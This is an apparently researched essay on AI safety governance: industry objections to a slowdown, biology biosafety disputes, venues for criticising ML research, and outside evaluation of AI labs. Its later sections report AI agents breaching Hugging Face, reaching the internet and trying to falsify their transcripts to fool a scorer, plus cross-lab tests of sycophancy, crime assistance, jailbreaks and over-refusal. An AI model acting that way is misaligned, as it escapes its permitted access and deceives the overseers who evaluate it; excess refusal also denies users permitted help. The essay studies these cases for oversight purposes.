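Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Sacks told the companies to stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic". Jensen Huang accused them of creating alarm to sell cybersecurity products. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel because a few dominant companies would set the rules and ask for relief from antitrust law.

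The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A shared limit on progress could protect the leading companies from rivals who are catching up, and safety rules may cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. The charge fits the admission of outside evaluators less well, because this would burden Anthropic and OpenAI but not their competitors. OpenAI also said it would put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. Coxon and Engels had given up jobs at leading companies, so not everyone who gave warnings stood to gain from them.

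The critics also have interests. A slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less urgently needed, and Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez accused. Gomez's objection still stands, because a few companies writing the rules may choose limits that suit them. Letting others help write the rules would answer it better than vouching for the companies' sincerity. Hassabis's proposed standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, could do this, although he expected the industry to pay for it.

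### Did the arguments or the incidents change the rules?

The changes to safety standards that companies made or promised in February and September 2026 only partly answered the specific objections critics had raised since 2023. Anthropic addressed the complaint that it overstated what its policy could guarantee, but mostly by promising less in version 3.0. The evaluators would meet the demand for outside scrutiny if they turn out to be independent. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the companies would remain in control of the arrangement until they made firm, public commitments.

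The fourth question, whether something else explains the change, is the hardest. Nearly everything in Amodei's plan predated the breach. In 2023, Musk and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause and for safety protocols that independent experts would audit. The same year, Christiano suggested that governments might limit how fast the computing power behind the best models grows, and noted that models at ASL-4, two levels above Claude 2, would require an affirmative case for safety. Anthropic had promised to write such a case once its models could do the work of a junior researcher, but then turned the promise into a recommendation in version 3.0.

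Anthropic had loosened its commitments after more than two years of argument without an incident on this scale. Two months after the breach, it and OpenAI were offering to give outsiders access and calling for slower development. This suggests that the incident pushed the companies to take up proposals from the earlier arguments. But this is only one case, and Coxon's resignation, growing public alarm and the companies' plans to sell shares all fell within the same few weeks and may also have contributed.

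The breach did not persuade everyone. Zuckerberg and Huang knew about it and concluded that companies could manage by themselves, and Trump called the renewed fears a "hoax". The breach seems to have persuaded mainly people who already had a theory that explained it. Even they had agreed on little that anyone could enforce. Jakub Pachocki's November proposal for common training limits finally gave the speed limit a unit of measurement, but that unit was disputed.

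## Two safety disputes in biology for comparison

Biologists have twice argued about whether to stop research that might start an epidemic. They largely settled the first dispute, over recombinant DNA, within eight years. The second, over making viruses more transmissible, began in 2011 and continues. Both led to a voluntary pause in research, whereas AI companies have mostly only discussed a joint pause.

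### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually copied the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

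It lasted until February 1975, when 155 people, 21 of them journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They disagreed about how large the risks were and what to do about them. James Watson had signed the letter but now opposed restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg feared that guidelines would harden into law. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, describe how the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. Nearly all of them agreed that most of the research could go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set out four levels:

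| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
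| High | Work that could create a severe danger to health or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

A few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, were to be postponed. The weakened bacteria mattered as much as the air locks, because a microbe that cannot survive outside the laboratory does little harm if it escapes. The organisers called the levels provisional and recommended yearly meetings to reassess them.

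In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on these recommendations. The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them, like the hiring committees in the hidden-profile experiments, lacked facts that other people had. They had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain, was to become an epidemic pathogen.

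The NIH brought these experts together at a workshop in June 1977. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also tested the danger directly. They put DNA from a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. Opponents had sued to block this experiment, although it was designed to measure the risk they feared.

Even so, revised guidelines took effect only in January 1979, because the NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for making them. The new version included a procedure, and the rules then changed quickly, as Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The NIH lowered its containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines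 voluntary, and the NIH's advisory committee discussed their proposal in April 1981. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

This looks like error correction. Critics said the rules overestimated a particular danger, researchers collected evidence about it, and the NIH relaxed the relevant rules. But scientists also wanted to avoid legislation, and the historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that they used the 1977 workshop to prevent it. She also argues that the workshop's reassuring conclusion about K-12 epidemics did not cover every hazard. She may be right about the motives, but the conclusion has held up well. After three decades of experiments, nobody had accidentally created a new epidemic pathogen, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over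 the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. The organisers invited reporters, but they limited attendance mainly to people who did such research or had relevant expertise, and proposed that nobody copy or distribute the recordings. They also kept the agenda narrow. One session dealt with ethics and law, but the final statement covered accidental hazards and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes.

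A narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in four days, because they could decide how to contain a bacterium without deciding whether people should redesign living things. But people who had been left out still objected. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held contentious hearings on experiments at its universities, an environmental group sued to stop the research, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff argued that the NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the work.

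The NIH and its parent department answered part of this criticism. Fredrickson held public hearings and published the records, and in 1978 the department's secretary expanded the advisory committee to include more people from outside science. Fredrickson worried that the new members would not understand the technology, but later supported the change because it eased political tensions. The NIH continued to do both jobs, however, which left Chargaff's objection partly unanswered.

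Consulting too few infection experts made the first rules less accurate, and leaving out the public made people less willing to accept them. An AI company that asks outside biologists to check its biological tests may get the expertise it needs but still leave out the public.

### Making pathogens more transmissible

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that such a virus could escape or that someone could copy it as a weapon. Researchers voluntarily halted the work in January 2012, initially for 60 days, and resumed a year later. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported new US rules the following month.

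The dispute continued after the pause. In July 2014, after several accidents at US government laboratories, scientists in the Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, answered that researchers could do such work safely and that good laboratories and training protect people better than limits on experiments.

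Marc Lipsitch, a member of the Cambridge Working Group, and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk. From American accident records, they estimated a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would catch the pathogen under study. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that these records did not reflect the extra precautions in his laboratory, such as vaccinating the staff. He calculated that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

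These estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, mostly because the two sides made different assumptions about precautions and human error. Ordinary experiments couldn't close the gap, because researchers can't release the virus to see how it spreads among people, and serious accidents are too rare for one laboratory's accident-free record to prove much.

The benefits are just as hard to measure. In *Headwinds and harm*, a 2026 post for a group that campaigns against this research, Wain-Hobson asks for one example of dangerous enhancement that helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. Scientists for Science had argued that the benefits of research are often unexpected and build up over time. If so, the lack of a good example after a few years proves little, but the argument also makes it hard to say when supporters should give up.

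Incentives may also have mattered. Some of the scientists who called for a pause in 1974 wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they would gain if the danger turned out to be small. Many critics of research on enhanced viruses had no such experiments to return to, whereas their opponents' careers depended on that research. COVID-19 then made the dispute more bitter because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory.

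### A compromise that did not last

The US government paused funding for some of these experiments, on influenza, SARS and MERS, in October 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a framework for reviewing proposals that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the White House announced rules that would widen the review, though by less than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

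Experts on both sides liked the 2024 rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave them an A minus, though he wanted the government to tell the public more about the research it reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was also positive but warned that much depended on how officials interpreted the rules. The two disagreed about the danger, yet came fairly close to accepting the same procedure. They do not represent everyone on their sides, but their reactions suggest that people can accept the same rule without agreeing on the size of the risk.

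The rules were due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered stricter ones, and the United States Government (2026) issued them in July 2026. They ban federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible. A single review body must examine less clear cases before an agency can fund them. A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected results of the banned kind may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

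Lipsitch and Gronvall both criticize this version in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Lipsitch says officials could apply it too permissively or too restrictively, and Gronvall thinks its purpose is to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Forty projects the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Wain-Hobson, by contrast, called the policy excellent in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, so the government had imposed a standard without bringing the two sides together.

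### Which conditions hold for AI?

Five differences may help explain why one dispute ended and the other did not. Two cases are too few to show which differences mattered, and other explanations, such as the pandemic, are possible.

| | Recombinant DNA | Enhanced pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could researchers test the risk? | Largely, for the commonest bacteria | Hardly | For some abilities of existing models |
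| Could one funder enforce a rule? | For most of the research | Only for work it funded | No |
| How large was the community? | Small enough for its leaders to meet | Few laboratories, but many researchers under the rules | Thousands of researchers, but few frontier companies |
| How much commercial money was at stake? | Little in 1975, more by 1980 | Relatively little | A great deal |
| Did the rules have a built-in date for revision? | No, but a revision procedure from 1978 | The 2014 funding pause had no fixed end | Often no, and companies can revise their own rules at will |

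AI researchers can test some dangers, as they did in the trial of novices doing laboratory work, but developers had released stronger models before the results of that trial appeared. Researchers who want to relax or tighten an AI standard must therefore show that results from old models apply to new ones. Biologists working with K-12 hardly had to do this, because the bacterium was much the same in 1981 as in 1975, so evidence about it remained useful.

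The NIH could withhold grants from a university that broke its rules, and most companies chose to follow the rules too. No funder has comparable power over AI research, because the leading companies pay for their own work. A government could bind AI companies by law, but the biology disputes offer little guidance on how to pass such a law. Congress passed none of the twelve bills on recombinant DNA, and the 2026 policy on pathogens states that stopping privately funded work would need further legislation.

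The number of people in AI who must agree on a safety standard depends on the standard. The heads of the companies that train frontier models are few enough to meet in one room, so a pause in training could in principle begin with a meeting like Asilomar. Many more people would have to follow a rule about sharing models, as OpenAI learned when two graduate students copied GPT-2.

Money is the clearest difference. When scientists met at Asilomar, recombinant DNA had no practical applications, so a pause delayed their research and perhaps let others make a discovery first. An AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors to a rival. In 1982 the committee voted to keep the guidelines mandatory, but they did not bind private companies and the NIH had already relaxed many of them, so the vote does not show that safety rules can withstand commercial pressure.

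Neither dispute involved rules with a firm date for revision, so they cannot show how well such a date works. They do show the harm of having no procedure for changing the rules. The 1976 guidelines were too hard to change, whereas AI companies' safety frameworks may be too easy to change. The procedure that the NIH adopted in 1978 avoided both problems. The agency had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its committee met, the committee discussed the proposal and any public comments in an open session, and the director then decided. An AI company could adopt the same steps without waiting for a law. It would still make the final decision, but critics could respond to a plan to drop a commitment before the company dropped it.

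## Ways to publish and answer criticism

Someone who finds a mistake in an AI paper has no procedure like the NIH's to rely on, so she has to find somewhere to publish her objection and hope the authors respond. Longino's first two conditions for useful criticism, venues and uptake, roughly match these steps.

### Why conferences rarely correct their mistakes

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, especially NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why these conferences correct errors badly and proposes a remedy. Reviewers have only a few weeks, which is usually too short to find a deep flaw and prove that it matters. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade, and the number of qualified reviewers has not kept up. The big conferences generally have nobody who can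 print a correction or retract a paper, as a journal's permanent editors can. A flawed paper therefore stays in the record unless its authors withdraw it, which they hardly ever do.

Critics also get little credit. Reviewers who are indifferent to a paper will seldom be excited by a correction to it. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. He described this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field would not value one.

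Mistakes can therefore survive for years. One of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples concerns "best-of-*n*" sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. Researchers use the method to study what goes wrong when developers select too hard for a high score, so they need to know how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. In 2020 a paper from OpenAI gave this distance, called the KL divergence, as

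log n − (n − 1)/n.

For four answers, the formula gives a distance of about 0.64, using natural logarithms. But if the model always answers a question in exactly the same way, choosing the best of four answers changes nothing, so the true distance is zero. Later papers showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when a model rarely gives the same answer twice, so the mistake may have done little harm to studies of long answers. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had gone back to check.

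Another case they cite concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a model. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a well-known 2019 paper, argued that these inputs exploit patterns in the data that are real but invisible to people. Preetum Nakkiran responded in the online journal Distill with adversarial examples that exploited no such pattern and were errors by the model. His critique has about 2% as many citations as the original paper.

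That figure is less damning than it looks, because a reader could reasonably cite the original alone. Distill also published a reply from the original authors, who accepted that such examples exist but denied that they contradict the main claim. The critic had somewhere to publish and got an answer, which is what Longino asked for. Unfortunately, Distill went on indefinite hiatus in 2021.

Several of the paper's other examples are disputes involving Schaeffer or his co-authors, and they acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. They do not estimate how many accepted papers contain serious errors. Their account of the missing procedures is easier to trust, since anyone can check whether a conference publishes corrections.

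### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the big conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably beginning with a pilot. Researchers could submit criticism of their own or other people's conference papers. Reviewers would consider whether a submission is rigorous and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim or method, and how influential the criticised work is. The conference would link each accepted critique and the original paper to each other.

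The criticised authors would take part in the review. Reviewers might check, for instance, that these authors knew about the objections and had a proper chance to respond. The proposal leaves open whether the criticised authors could also recommend rejection. They know the work best but have the most to lose, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves complain that critics can face strong opposition from reviewers connected with the paper they criticise. Printing the criticised authors' reply beside the critique, without giving them a vote, would bring most of the benefit with less of this risk.

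The track could attract personal attacks, trivial complaints and organised campaigns against researchers with highly cited papers. The proposed criteria would exclude submissions that discuss people instead of research or only quibble over details. A refutation can also be wrong. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict standards and perhaps several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers. These precautions are sensible, but they would take up more of reviewers' already scarce time.

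Opponents can also point out that the main tracks already accept important refutations. A 2021 NeurIPS paper won an award for showing that many supposed advances in reinforcement learning were not improvements. But that paper re-examined more than 16 prominent publications, up to six years old. A critic with one good objection to one paper has much less to offer a reviewer looking for something new.

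### Position papers

Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in a track for position papers, which argue for a course of action rather than report a result. ICML introduced such a track in 2024, and NeurIPS did the same in 2025. NeurIPS told its reviewers to judge these papers "regardless of whether a reviewer agrees with the position", which is useful for anyone with an unpopular view.

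*Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports 657 submissions. After withdrawals and early rejections, 496 remained, and NeurIPS accepted 40 of them, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The organisers chose a small number so that they could give each paper more attention, but later said that future tracks should aim to accept more.

A position paper suits some criticism better than a refutation would. Many disputes about safety standards concern what developers ought to do, and no experiment could refute either side. But NeurIPS (2026) may reject a position paper that clearly fits another track, so a critic who has rerun an experiment and obtained a different result would have to submit to the main track, where Schaeffer and colleagues expect such work to meet indifference. NeurIPS also encourages discussion of opposing views in position papers but does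 not require it.

A change to the track's own rules is a small, clear example of error correction. In 2025 the organisers replaced authors' replies to reviewers with a survey, partly because research suggested that replies can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Authors complained that they could not discuss possible changes with their reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) restored the discussion for 2026 and gave this complaint as the reason. Most changes to companies' safety policies lack this combination of a specific objection, a change that answers it and a recorded reason.

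However, an open track can attract papers that break its rules. In 2026 the track received 969 submissions and required people to write the papers substantially themselves. Using detection software and other evidence, NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions without review for breaking this rule and asked for proof that another 123 had complied. A track for refutations might have the same problem, because AI models can now produce a plausible complaint about a paper much faster than a reviewer can check it.

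### Reproducing published results

NeurIPS has also adopted something closer to what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. It made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its December 2026 conference, as a trial. The challenge began in 2018 as an exercise in which researchers chose a paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what happened. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the usual emphasis on novelty gives people little reason to do such work, and promises to value a careful attempt that fails to reproduce a result as highly as one that confirms it. The announcement gives no submission or acceptance figures for the earlier rounds.

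NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires studies to first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with continuous submissions. A committee then checks only that they suit the track. This avoids the conference's rushed reviewing. But the studies appear at NeurIPS only as presentations and remain part of TMLR's proceedings, so their authors get less credit than they would for a NeurIPS paper.

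The track also covers less than the proposal did. It accepts only studies of papers published since 2025, which rules out a study of the 2020 formula for best-of-*n* sampling. Reproducibility has to be the main subject, but some misleading papers have results that can be reproduced. For example, several prominent papers predicted "model collapse", a rapid decline in quality as developers train new AI models on the output of old ones. In their experiments, each new model was trained only on its predecessor's output. Critics, including some of Schaeffer's co-authors, kept real data in the training mix and found little or no decline. The original results were correct, but the assumption behind them was unrealistic. The new track welcomes studies of whether a claim generalises, so it might accept a critique like this one. However, the call does not provide for a reply from the original authors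 or a link from their paper to the new study.

Hugging Face tried a much faster method in the summer of 2026. Its project *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to pick a paper from the conference, have an AI coding agent test its claims and publish a log of the work. In 19 days, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. About half of the papers had at least one claim that the project counted as verified, and 23% had at least one it counted as false or contested.

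The 23% is not an error rate for ICML, because an automated judge assessed the logs, many tests were smaller than the original experiments, and separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. The project is more useful for showing where a human expert should look. Such projects may also soon bring authors far more criticism than they can answer, much of it mistaken, so somebody will have to decide which objections deserve a reply.

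### Forums

Much of the argument about AI safety takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a more specialised site. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the site to October 2018. The Alignment Forum's founders considered conferences and journals old-fashioned and thought a forum could review research faster and more comprehensively.

The disputes over OpenAI's perplexity limit and METR's time horizons showed that they were right about the speed. Neither critic had to persuade an editor that the subject was interesting.

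LessWrong also lets readers vote on a comment twice, once for its quality and once for whether they agree with it. If a comment scores +40 for quality and −15 for agreement, readers found it well worth reading but thought it was wrong. With only one kind of vote, the same comment might have been ranked too low for most readers to see, and its author might have learned to post what everyone already believed. The second vote should therefore weaken the pressure to conform that Weatherall and O'Connor modelled, though it doesn't remove that pressure. Votes from users with high scores also count for more. Longino wanted expertise to carry weight, but these scores reflect popularity with other users, which is a poor substitute for expertise.

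Forums have been less successful at reviewing every post. No editor makes sure that someone competent has read each one. A popular post may attract several experts who check every step, while a less popular one with an equally serious mistake may get only two comments.

Membership is also narrow, partly by design. Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". Anyone can join LessWrong and comment there, but only approved members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. This keeps the discussion technical and spares researchers from repeatedly explaining the basics. It also means that people who reject those basics, including many academics and most AI ethics researchers, are seldom there to object. They may never see an objection posted only on a forum, and if they do, they have no formal review to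 help them judge whether to take it seriously.

### A new journal and paid reviews

Other alignment researchers have returned to the idea of a journal. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026 and has since opened to submissions, is meant to combine the speed of a forum with proper review. Its founders plan to pay reviewers, typically $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one suggested scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and an excellent review would earn double that. Reviewers would also receive $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

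Paying reviewers could attract some who would otherwise be too busy. But people who work for government bodies generally cannot accept the money, including those at the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff wrote one of the sharpest critiques of research on scheming. The journal intends to let such reviewers send the money to charity, which its founders admit is a weaker incentive.

The journal's more interesting experiment is the "reviewer abstract", a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. A reviewer writes it, and the journal prints it beside the authors' own abstract. The authors can argue about the wording, but if they fail to persuade the reviewer or the editors, they must accept the summary or withdraw the paper. Readers therefore see the main criticism alongside the claim, rather than years later in a source with 2% of the paper's citations. The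 journal's founders tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference and saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers.

The Alignment Journal welcomes refutations of published results, and appeals can go to its full board of senior editors. But its scope leaves out most of the disputes described so far. It looks for claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared. It rejects tests of models' capabilities that make no theoretical advance, and for now is unlikely to review work on AI governance. A proof that a monitoring method cannot work would fit well, but a finding that METR's tasks are too few, or that a company's threshold is too vague, probably would not.

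The Unjournal, a non-profit founded in 2023, may provide some of this criticism. It commissions experts to evaluate research in public and has completed more than 55 sets of evaluations. Its founder, David Reinstein, has asked people which papers on AI economics and governance it should examine. Because it can choose which papers to evaluate, it does not depend on a critic willing to spend months on a refutation for little credit.

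### Who has to answer?

The channels differ in what a critic can publish, but none of them obliges anyone to answer an objection to work that is already in print:

| Channel | Expert review of the criticism | Role of the criticised authors |
|---|---|---|
| Refutations track (proposed) | Yes | They may respond during the review |
| Position-paper tracks | Yes | None |
| NeurIPS reproducibility track | Yes, by TMLR | None in the call for papers |
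| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | No | They may reply, and readers can see if they don't |
| Alignment Journal | Yes | They must deal with reviewers before publication, but not with later critics |

Authors have to take objections seriously while they wait for a decision on their paper. That pressure ends once a conference or journal accepts it, although this is when most readers first see the work and have a chance to find its flaws.

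Conferences could extend that pressure. NeurIPS already withholds reviews of researchers' own papers if they don't review other people's on time. It could also require researchers, before submitting their next paper, to answer any expert-reviewed critique of their work. Limiting the duty to reviewed critiques would protect authors from trivial complaints and organised campaigns. Some replies might be as empty as some of the NeurIPS impact statements, and an empty reply would not be uptake in Longino's sense. But if it were printed next to a strong objection, readers could at least see that the objection had not been answered.

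Such a rule would not apply to a company's system card or safety framework, because a company can publish these without a conference accepting them. The proposed refutations track would not cover them either, since it is for papers from machine-learning conferences, and the Alignment Journal would probably reject criticism of them. Critics of company rules therefore publish mainly on forums and blogs, where companies can most easily ignore the criticism.

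## Outside testing, review and protection for dissenting staff

Critics outside a company often cannot see the evidence they need to make a good objection. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan of GovAI warns that companies run new models internally before much safety testing and with some safeguards switched off. Chan also suspects that the tests companies publish do not reflect how they use the models. Employees see more, but confidentiality agreements may prevent them from telling anyone.

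### When rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other's tests would work.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude without the usual refusals played users and invented unusual situations, starting from 250 prompts. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with serious crimes, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 flattered users or agreed with them too readily. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of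 these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Anthropic's models would follow a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, resist jailbreaks, and avoid inventing facts or scheming. On some factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions and so made few false claims, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. Neither approach is clearly safer, but a company that tests only its own models may not notice that it has chosen between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

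Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, which makes that finding more credible. But Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning. They also warn that their absolute scores are not meaningful, because they chose the starting prompts fairly arbitrarily.

Neither company attributed any change in its safety rules to the exercise. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much less prone to flattery and to inventing facts, but it released GPT-5 only about a month after the tests ended, so most of the work must have come earlier. Bowman and colleagues say that through the exercise, Anthropic learned about its models' limitations and improved its testing tools.

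It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations over a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The deal would exclude unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Such tests would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

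### Outside review of the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe their six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had improvised. OpenAI did not pay them.

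The investigators also studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that could make intrusion look more typical than it was. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity.

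OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), differs from that of Wijk and colleagues mainly on the agents' motive. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents could produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts.

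The two accounts agree on most of the facts, since OpenAI also states that most agents already had the answers and that worries about the scorer kept many of them going. Still, the difference in emphasis matters for prevention. Hiding the answers better might stop an agent that is looking for them, but not one that already has them and wants to deceive the examiner. (OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.)

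The investigators could not examine everything they thought important. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that such an investigation should ask whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI's terms excluded both questions and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI has said that one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. An outsider would be well placed to ask why the warning did not reach them.

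Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. Investigators who depend on companies to invite them also have a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

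The investigation gave the public a better account of what happened, but there is little sign that it changed OpenAI's rules. OpenAI announced stricter isolation and more monitoring of its agents on the day both reports appeared. It attributed these changes to the breach and to the abilities of its next model, and the investigators had not been allowed to assess them.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report came closer to correcting an error. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and METR's updated review already covered the expected changes. METR published both versions of its review and an appendix listing the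 differences, so readers can check how its opinion changed. Such a revision would correct the argument in one document without changing what Anthropic must do when a model is dangerous.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for much longer, with access like an employee's. Amodei promised in his September essay that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with METR. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

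| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic may redact |
| Third (METR) | Like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Evaluators at the upper two levels can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it hides.

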